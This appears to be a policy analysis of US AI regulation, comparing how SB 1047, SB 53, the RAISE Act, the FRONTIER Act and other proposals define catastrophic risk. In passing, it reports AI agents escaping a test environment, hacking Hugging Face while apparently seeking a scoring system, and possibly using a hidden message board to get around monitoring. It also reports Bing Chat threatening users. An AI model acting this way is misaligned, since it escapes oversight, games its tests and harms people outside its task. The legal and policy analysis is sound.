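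A harm can be hard to define in a statute even when everyone recognises it. Obernolte gave an example in WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI*. Most people agree that deepfakes should not deceive voters, but an opponent who published an AI-generated picture of Darth Vader with an arm around Obernolte would call it parody. He thought the distinction might depend on whether a reasonable person would believe the picture was real. A court can apply that test, but not a general instruction to prevent misuse of AI.

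Companies need definite terms too. Obernolte told the Ripon Society that nobody would invest heavily in AI if Congress might make the investment worthless the next day. He therefore wanted rules with enough support in both parties to survive a change of majority. He also favoured passing many small bills over several years instead of one large one. That would let Congress deal with each harm as it came to understand it, but it conflicts with his aim of lasting rules, because developers would have to follow a law that changed every year.

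Senator Ted Cruz also asked for precision, but he wanted much less regulation. In *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives*, his statement to a 2023 Senate Commerce hearing, he said he did not discount the risks of AI but that "we must be precise about what these risks are". His colleagues had raised misinformation, discrimination and security. Cruz doubted that any of these was "worthy of new regulation", because existing laws covered much of what concerned his colleagues. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, prohibits discrimination whether or not the person discriminating uses AI. He called licensing "extremely onerous" and proposed that Congress pause before regulating.

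Cruz's colleagues had named three harms without persuading him. He also wanted them to show that existing law was inadequate. That test is reasonable for discrimination in lending, but it is harder to apply to a danger that no existing law was written to address.

Cruz also said that safety rules were often unworkable for start-ups, and Obernolte told WTOP that too much regulation could hurt "two guys trying to start the next Google in a garage somewhere". Vague rules are especially hard on small companies, which cannot afford lawyers to interpret them. Kapoor and Narayanan had accused the campaign for licensing of regulatory capture, but neither Cruz nor Obernolte did so in these remarks.

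### One model in a pacemaker and in a video game

Obernolte would let existing agencies regulate AI in the industries they already know, instead of requiring a licence. According to Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*, the House task force he chaired discussed a "broad-based licensing scheme" as well as stronger powers for those agencies. In November 2024, he told WTOP that the task force preferred to work through the agencies.

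Obernolte explained why at a conference in early 2026. According to MeriTalk, he said a model might be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker but "completely benign" in a video game. The Food and Drug Administration should examine the pacemaker, but the game needs no review. A regulator licensing the model itself would have to either hold the game to the pacemaker's standard or approve the model without knowing that someone would put it in a pacemaker. Obernolte wanted CAISI, the government's AI testing office, to develop tests and give them to each agency as a "toolbox", so that the agencies would not all have to become AI experts.

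Relying on existing agencies works if the harm comes from a product that one of them already regulates. No agency reviews a conversation in which a chatbot helps someone make a virus, because the chatbot's owner is not selling a medical device or anything else that needs approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, before there was a product. Supporters of licensing mostly worry about harms like these. The pacemaker example is a good argument against licensing AI in general, but it does not show that existing agencies can deal with these cases.

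### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have made developers of very large models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, but it would not have required a licence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) supported the bill as "the bare minimum" and pointed out that developers would not need a government agency's permission.

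Wiener's bill named the harms it was aimed at, including weapons that cause mass casualties, but Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, asked for evidence that such harms were likely. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing them. She contrasted them with "demonstrable" harms that were already hurting Californians, such as discrimination, misinformation and sexual deepfakes. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reported that she thought other AI bills before the legislature had "a firmer evidentiary basis".

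Lofgren also thought developers could not be sure they were complying. They had no standard test for whether a model could cause what the bill called a "critical harm", but they could be liable if it did. She feared they would stop publishing open-weight models as a result. She cited a federal study, published a month earlier, that recommended monitoring these models rather than restricting them. Eight days later, she and seven other House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill, according to a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats.

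Supporters disputed some of this. Lofgren had written that the bill would make companies follow government guidance that did not yet exist. The Nation (2024) replied that developers would only have to "consider" such guidance, and that the government had begun to supply it. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener also disputed several of her claims. The Nation's correction makes the bill look less demanding, but a requirement only to consider guidance gives developers no clear way of knowing whether they have done enough.

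Newsom also asked for evidence when he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. But in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". His main objection was that the bill would have covered a large model doing the most basic task but missed a small, specialised one that might be just as dangerous. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. This is a lower standard than proof that a model has already hurt people, because a forecast can meet it.

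In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. These criticisms are consistent if size is the wrong way to choose which models to regulate. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

The governor did commission the study. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he had asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and other experts to help produce it. Newsom, at least, did not use the call for evidence to avoid legislation altogether. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

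### Whether waiting for evidence means waiting for the harm

If a government waits for proof that a catastrophe can happen, the catastrophe may happen first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. A shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of failing on each flight would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing nine in a row (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Engineers therefore could not have shown from the flight record alone that the shuttle was safe, and they neglected other warnings.

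Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the head of an AI company told him that governments would not step in until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell suggested that this might be a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's financial system for weeks. The remark is second-hand, and the executive is unnamed. Gilman, who reports it in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, also describes evidence against the executive's prediction. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 because of what they might do, although no disaster had occurred.

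Casper and colleagues also doubt that the evidence will become available by itself, since the companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company corrected the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn much from the episode. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. It is easier to count the slurs in a chatbot's answers, for example, than to measure the chatbot's effect on a society over ten years.

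Their most pointed argument is about motive. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research when they wanted to avoid regulation. Casper and colleagues place a sentence from the House Democrats' letter to Newsom between one from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The sentences sound alike, but by 1965 doctors had many lung cancer deaths to study, and nobody has a comparable record of deaths from frontier AI. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer comparison because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it.

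The demand for evidence can still cause delay, whatever the motive behind it. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, although Congress had no federal rules to replace the states' rules. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, told her colleagues they were "putting the cart before the horse", according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing*. Obernolte replied that he wanted the ban to last "months, not years" and that it would bring everyone to the negotiating table. He later told MeriTalk's audience that the ban's supporters had meant only to start a conversation, and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House. The Senate removed it. If it had become law, the states would have lost much of their power to act while Congress was still deciding which harms it wanted to prevent.

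### Laws that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose using the law to get the evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is also a reason to adopt process regulation that would produce evidence.

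They list fifteen measures that a government could adopt without first agreeing on which AI risks are real. For instance, developers would register their largest models, report serious incidents, pay for outside risk assessments and record how they would shut a system down. Courts could compare one company's records with another's, which would discourage developers from filing empty documents. By the authors' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen measures, and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

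They consider the burden negligible compared with the risks, since at worst some companies would fill in forms unnecessarily. That is probably right for registration but too optimistic for outside assessments, which can be expensive for a small developer.

The distinction does little to help the case for licensing. If an agency can refuse a licence because a model seems too dangerous, licensing is substantive regulation, which Casper and colleagues say a government may have good reason to postpone. Their argument supports registration, audits and incident reports, which Congress could require while still letting developers release their models.

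*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, is closer to this position than the dispute suggests. It asks for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and also recommends a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues criticise it for not specifying what regulators should do about any of these, and for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to AI companies. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group published an article on the subject in *Science*, with more emphasis on using policy to generate evidence.

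The 2024 article also proposes a blueprint of policies for different conditions, which a legislature could turn into a conditional law. For example, Congress could require a developer to restrict a model's help with making viruses within thirty days of an independent trial showing that the model at least doubled novices' success. Sceptics could support the law because nothing would happen without evidence, and legislators who feared a pandemic could support it because Congress would not have to start a new debate when the evidence came. They would need to agree only on the test and the response, though someone would still have to run the trial in time.

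### What a trial found about novices and viruses

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report one such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

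For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a laboratory on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus that turns cells fluorescent green. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

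The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance.

The chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers recorded, the share of participants who reached the stage was also higher in the AI group. But the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

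The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

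This result would not have triggered a restriction under the imaginary law above, but it would not have shown that the models were safe either, because a true doubling lies inside the range. The result also came late. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper is dated February 2026, by which time the companies had released newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because later tools make fewer mistakes with DNA and people are getting better at using them. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to build.

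The trial does give legislators a reason to put less weight on test scores than on laboratory trials when judging whether AI helps amateurs. Models already outscore people on written tests of practical virology, as DeepSeek's R1 did in 2025, but most of the novices in the trial could not make a virus even with access to strong models.

### What simulated attacks found about hacking

Hacking tests leave much less to inference, because the model can carry out the attack itself instead of advising a beginner on lab work. The leading American models completed an average of 89 per cent of the steps in a simulated network attack that the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI set in July 2026.

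A simulation with the models' safeguards switched off cannot show how often an attack would succeed against a real company, whose staff might notice and block it. But OpenAI's agents broke into a real company that same month, so there is now little doubt that frontier models can attack computer systems.

By late 2026 the evidence of danger was therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for engineered viruses. This is a problem for supporters of licensing who rely mainly on the threat of a pandemic. Damage from cyberattacks is usually easier to repair than damage from a pandemic, so the threat of cyberattacks does less to justify requiring approval before release. Legislators who fear a pandemic have to argue more from how bad it would be and how quickly models are improving than from what models have been shown to do in a laboratory.

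### Who changed position

On 23 July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among its first supporters. The bill would require transparency, independent audits and incident reporting from the largest AI developers. Obernolte said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In 2023 he had complained that nobody could say what they feared about AI. How well his bill answers that complaint depends on how it defines "catastrophic risk".

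Obernolte had also moved beyond regulating only the uses of AI, since the bill applies directly to developers. The experiments seem unlikely to have caused this change. The L.A. Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), based partly on an interview with him, links the new mood in Congress to a series of incidents at AI companies and to public distrust of the industry. In the column, Obernolte said the bill had been "a long time in the making".

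*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft bill on 4 June, five weeks before the breach of Hugging Face, and that it already contained safety rules for the largest models. The breach therefore did not prompt the bill, though it may have won it some support. In September Obernolte was still hoping for a committee hearing in November.

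Senator Cruz also shifted, from proposing a pause before regulating in 2023 to helping negotiate an AI safety bill by September 2026. Eshoo, who signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047, has left Congress. Her successor, Sam Liccardo, told Saxena that his priority is catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend.

On 14 September, two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow down, President Trump took the opposite view in six social media posts. He called it a hoax that AI would destroy the world and that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to Gulf News' *I am the hoax buster*. Speaker Johnson said the next day that the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", Truthout reports in *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

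Trump had chosen the fear that was easiest to ridicule, as Obernolte had been doing for three years. Obernolte went on to ask which other harms Congress should prevent, while Trump concluded that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Trump's officials had already acted on a more specific fear in June, when they suspended Anthropic's models.

Some critics of the doomsday warnings still want safeguards. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that AI agents act of their own volition, but accepts that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with software that is neither conscious nor autonomous. It recommends examining the "actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes", most of which it expects to resemble older risks that need less sweeping remedies. Obernolte asked for something similar in 2023, and a bill can provide it only by spelling out those pathways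 in its definitions.

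## How bills define the threat

Three states have now written into law which AI disasters they want to prevent, and they use almost the same words. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Its text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. In that incident the model must also do at least one of three things:

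- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and comes about through one of the three routes. A model that could escape its developer's control does not pose a catastrophic risk unless the escape could foreseeably hurt dozens of people or cost more than a billion dollars. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm and the three routes together, as if any one of them were enough.

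New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", but amendments replaced it with California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in share value does not count as damage to property. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

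Obernolte's federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the two numbers in California's definition but changes the routes to harm. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) also recommends a definition in line with California's. The draft bill Anthropic later shared with members of Congress is private, but Baker Botts has summarised it.

The table compares these definitions with the one in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

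| | SB 1047 | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | As in the states | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
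| Route | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model with limited oversight; other harm of comparable severity | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | As in the states, but with cyber weapons added, and help with any weapon must be "not publicly available" | Biological weapon; cyberattack; escape from the developer's control |
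| Model's part | Causes or materially enables the harm | Developer's work on the model materially contributes | As in the states | Risk comes from the model by a listed route |
| Likelihood | Unreasonable risk | Foreseeable and material risk | As in the states, but "present or impending" before officials can halt a model | Foreseeable and near-term |
| Exclusions | Information an ordinary person could get without a covered model; harm from combined software if the model added little | Information available from a source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm from combined software if the model added little; in New York, falls in share value | As in New York | None mentioned by Baker Botts |

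### Size, route and cause

The numbers are easy to apply after a disaster, when people can count casualties and add up losses. SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties", and its $500 million threshold was half the later one. New York and the FRONTIER Act exclude falls in share prices because a data breach can cut a company's market value by $5 billion in a day, even if it destroys far less than that.

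The bills differ more in the routes to harm they cover than in the numbers they set. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step as it breaks into a bank and steals $2 billion. The three state definitions would not cover this, because the model did not help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, act without human oversight, or evade anyone's control. They therefore omit what may be the most obvious misuse of a model that can hack. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure, and the FRONTIER Act would probably cover the bank theft because it adds cyber weapons to the list.

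According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft includes cyberattacks without mentioning oversight but leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had named four kinds of catastrophic risk that the rules should address, but the draft lets the government block a model for only three.

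These lists are still open to interpretation because neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act defines "cyberattack" or explains what it means to evade control. An agent that copies itself onto an outside computer has clearly evaded control, but lawyers could disagree about one that ignores an instruction to stop and finishes its task ten minutes later.

California's wording requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. A terrorist, a careless laboratory supplier and a chatbot could all contribute materially to the same attack. The original RAISE Act was stricter, since harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Almost no chatbot users are terrorists, so a mass poisoning is hardly ever the probable consequence of releasing a chatbot, even one that would make such an attack much easier. California's wording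 avoids this problem but does not settle how large a contribution has to be.

The definition also covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. It therefore includes disasters that happen during testing or follow the theft of an unreleased model, which a definition limited to released products would miss.

### Likelihood and exclusions

None of the bills gives a probability. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that under SB 1047 a developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The later laws refer to a "foreseeable and material" risk, while a separate Illinois bill would have covered any risk that was "foreseeable and non-trivial", which sounds like a lower bar. A 1 per cent chance of a pandemic is surely material. A chance of one in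 100,000 might be too, if the pandemic could kill millions, but a developer cannot tell from the statute.

The FRONTIER Act adds a second test of timing. Officials could halt a model only over an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "present or impending". This describes the risk, so the disaster itself could be years away. A model that might help someone start a pandemic in three years arguably poses a present risk from the day it is released. Read this way, the word "imminent" would restrain officials much less than it appears to. Anthropic's draft requires a "near-term" risk, according to Baker Botts, which seems closer to what most people mean by "imminent".

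The FRONTIER Act also defines how much risk is acceptable. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose Hobart's model would bring $20 billion in benefits but had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. A model with the same risk but only $5 billion in benefits would fail. This is a reasonable way to weigh ordinary costs, but it lets a developer justify a larger risk to the public by pointing to a more profitable product.

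The exclusions protect developers from blame for dangers they did not increase, such as those from information already in a library. A developer is also not responsible when someone combines its model with other software and the model contributes nothing important to the harm. The exclusion for lawful federal activity has a different purpose. Without it, a frontier model that helped the armed forces plan a lawful strike could count as a catastrophic risk under state law.

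### Naming weapons without numbers, or a kind of system

Legislators have also tried definitions without a casualty count. In April 2024, senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) proposed a framework that tied federal oversight to "extreme" biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from AI. A developer would have needed a licence before releasing a frontier model, but reviewers would have considered only whether there were enough safeguards against those four risks. The framework led to the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which did not pass.

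The framework shows that licensing does not have to be vague. Obernolte had objected in 2023 that an agency would know no better than Congress which outcomes to prevent, but under the framework Congress would have told the agency. However, the framework did not define how much damage made a cyber risk extreme, and it covered loss of control only if that led to one of its four dangers. By September 2026 Ted Cruz was describing an even shorter list. Semafor reported that he said he was working on a bill to address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

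The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines a kind of system instead of a harm. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to a summary of the bill quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the term covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". It also covers systems capable enough to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

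An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to predict how a superintelligent system would cause a disaster. But the summary's first test depends on which tasks count and which humans are the comparison. Models already outscore people on written tests of practical virology, so if beating people at one difficult task is enough, the bill would ban products that millions of people use. If a system has to match people at everything, a very dangerous one could remain legal because it is bad at an unrelated task such as folding laundry. The second test comes closer to describing a harm, but no laboratory can safely measure whether a system is able to overthrow a government.

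### Four cases

The definitions look similar but give different results when applied to particular events. In this table, "too small" and "too gradual" mean that the case is not the kind of disaster the law describes, although a model could still pose a risk of a worse one.

| | Hugging Face breach | Novice makes a known pathogen | $900 million cyberattack, no deaths | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
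| SB 1047 | Too small | Doubtful | Covered if it hits critical infrastructure or the model acts largely alone | Probably not covered |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Too small | Probably covered | Too small | Too gradual |
| FRONTIER Act | Too small, but a reportable incident | Doubtful | Too small | Too gradual, though parts may be reportable |
| Anthropic's draft | Too small | Covered if near-term | Too small | Probably not covered |
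| Four senators' framework | Cyber risk covered, no minimum size | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Superintelligence ban | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Covered only if a system is capable enough |

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident involved two of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nobody was hurt, and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. Baker Botts finds that no incident recently disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused widespread deaths or damage on that scale.

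The breach could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. If the same agents could foreseeably have disabled a payments network, their developer was running such a risk even if they never did so. An official would have to argue that the agents' actions showed they might have done this, and OpenAI could answer that the agents were looking for a test's scoring system, not a way to cause damage.

The bills partly deal with this problem by also defining a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. California, New York and Illinois count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also count a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring, but only if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A prosecutor might argue that the agents' improvised message board was deception, while OpenAI might argue that it was a flaw in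 the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one is injured. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a self-described non-lawyer, takes this to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment. That seems the natural reading, so the breach would have been reportable under the federal bill. SB 1047 would also have counted a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

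Suppose a model helps someone with no training make a virus that could kill thousands, and scientists published the virus's genetic sequence years ago. The size of the harm and the way it is caused clearly fit the definition. But the exclusion for public information might apply, because every fact the model supplied might be in a textbook or a journal.

Whether the exclusion applies depends on what the novice gets from the model. It applies if the model reproduces a published protocol. But if the model explains what went wrong in a photographed experiment, no library contains that explanation "in a substantially similar form", as the three state laws require for the exclusion. Most of what an expert tutor provides is this kind of explanation, so the state laws probably cover the case. A developer also can't cite a rival's chatbot as the public source, because the laws require a source other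 than a foundation model.

SB 1047 was more generous to developers. It excluded information that an ordinary person could get from anything except a "covered" model, meaning one of the largest and most expensive, so answers from smaller models counted as public. *My takes on SB 1047*, an online discussion of the bill, includes the argument that this made the exclusion very wide, almost as if the large model had to do "novel intellectual labor" before its developer could be responsible. The exclusion would have grown as small models improved.

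The FRONTIER Act may bring back the same difficulty. It repeats California's exclusion but changes the route from "expert-level" help to help "that is not publicly available". This is an improvement in one respect, because patient help at a beginner's level would count if nobody could get it elsewhere. But the route, unlike the exclusion, has no wording that sets aside other foundation models. If a free Chinese model could tutor the novice equally well, Hobart could argue that its own model's help was publicly available. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the exclusion's last few words to the route.

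SB 1047 would have covered a cyberattack that cost $900 million if it hit critical infrastructure, or if a model with limited human oversight committed it as a crime. Every later definition with a dollar threshold excludes the attack because the threshold is $1 billion. The four senators' framework would cover it because the framework has no minimum.

Any threshold produces cases like this. The exact threshold matters less before a release than after an attack, because nobody can forecast damage to the nearest $100 million. Suppose Hobart's experts give $900 million as their middle estimate of the cost of an attack with its model, with a 5 per cent chance that the cost is more than ten times that and a 5 per cent chance that it is less than a tenth. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve in multiples instead of dollars, the chance that the attack costs more than $1 billion is about 47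 per cent, which is plainly a material risk. If their middle estimate were only $100 million, with the same spread, the chance would still be 5 per cent.

An attack can therefore fall outside the definition even though the model that made it possible fell within it before the attack. This makes the law less predictable, but it makes sense if the purpose is prevention, because a developer releasing a model cannot rely on the damage stopping at $900 million.

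People could lose control of AI slowly, without any agent attacking anyone. Over ten years, companies, banks and government offices might hand more and more decisions to AI agents. By the end, officials would be unable to switch the agents off without closing hospitals and stopping pensions, and nobody would be able to say when people had lost control.

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not cover a slow loss of control because they require a single incident. For the same reason, they would not cover some quicker harms. If a model committed 10,000 unconnected frauds of $200,000 each, it would steal $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. SB 1047 did not always require one event, and it referred expressly to a "series of cyberattacks". Its final category, other grave harms of comparable severity, might have covered a slow loss of control, though a judge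 would probably have hesitated to read it that broadly.

Anthropic's draft refers to a model escaping its developer's control, but in this case the developers and their customers gave control away. The FRONTIER Act might require reports if particular models escaped control during those ten years, but not if they all followed instructions. The superintelligence ban comes closest to covering this case, because it would forbid systems able to dominate people even if they had not yet done so. But a society could become dependent on thousands of agents even if none of them were superintelligent.

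Few people would want an official to halt a model because of a ten-year trend. Whether slow loss of control is a real danger is disputed. If it is, Congress would have to define it by something it could measure as the loss happens, such as whether hospitals and power companies can still operate without their AI systems. Such a rule would apply more to the organisations that use AI than to the developers of frontier models.

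### Why officials can test an ability but only forecast a harm

An early version of SB 1047 defined the threat by a model's "hazardous capability", according to a 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A model had such a capability if people could use it to cause mass casualties with a weapon, or at least $500 million of damage in one of the ways the bill listed, and if doing so would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. The version the legislature passed referred instead to the harm itself.

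The difference matters for approval before release. Once training ends, testers can measure some of a model's abilities in a few days, for example by counting how many software flaws it exploits, though a laboratory trial with novices like the one in 2025 takes longer. They can't measure a harm that hasn't happened yet, and whether it happens depends on what other people do after the release.

Suppose tests show that Hobart's model completes 60 per cent of simulated attacks. To forecast the chance of a disaster in the coming year, someone must also estimate the chances that a skilled criminal tries such an attack, that he gets round the model's safeguards, and that the victim fails to stop him. With invented but plausible estimates of 10, 20 and 10 per cent, the chance of a disaster is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.12 per cent. With estimates of 50, 80 and 50 per cent, it is 12 per cent. Two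 careful experts could therefore agree about the test results and still differ by a factor of a hundred on the chance of a disaster.

A licensing board could therefore justify its decisions more easily if the law set its criteria by what a model can do. The board could publish the test in advance, and a developer that was refused a licence could ask someone else to repeat the measurement. An objective test would also make the licence easier to defend under the First Amendment.

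Whether a capability is dangerous depends on who has access to it, what safeguards surround it and whether everybody has it already. A bank's security team, for example, wants a model that finds software flaws. The early version of SB 1047 partly allowed for this, because its definition of a hazardous capability depended on how much harder the harm would be to cause without such a model. To declare a model safe, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that it had a hazardous capability or came close to one, with a margin for later modifications. This standard was very difficult to meet, because clean test results alone were rarely enough.

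SB 53 combines the two approaches. The legislature names the harm, and each large developer must define thresholds for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could cause it. For example, Hobart might decide that a model crosses the biological threshold if it doubles novices' success rate in a laboratory trial. Legislators therefore don't have to write technical tests that would soon be out of date. The weakness is that the developer chooses the threshold, so a company in a hurry can set it high.

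The FRONTIER Act has the same structure, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. The official could narrow the differences between companies by requiring every framework to include certain tests. This makes Obernolte's demand that Congress name the bad outcomes compatible with Newsom's demand for a law that follows the evidence, since the tests can change while the outcomes stay in the statute.

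### What a short list leaves out

A narrow definition of the threat restrains officials. When the commerce secretary suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026, he cited the risk that foreign military intelligence users would obtain them, but he did not explain what those users could do with them. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, he would have had to connect the models to a single incident with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic reported that older models could write equivalent attack code. If that was right, he would also have had trouble claiming that the new models gave help that was not publicly available.

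Listing specific harms leaves out some serious ones. Suppose an AI trading agent follows its instructions and sets off a market crash. It has not committed theft or escaped its owner's control, and New York and the FRONTIER Act do not count the fall in share prices as damage. The lists also omit the harms that Zoe Lofgren called demonstrable in 2024, such as sexual deepfakes, though other laws may deal with those better. Legislators asked for a named harm and for evidence of it. The state definitions name harms precisely, but these are mostly events that have not happened, so the definitions do not meet the request for evidence.

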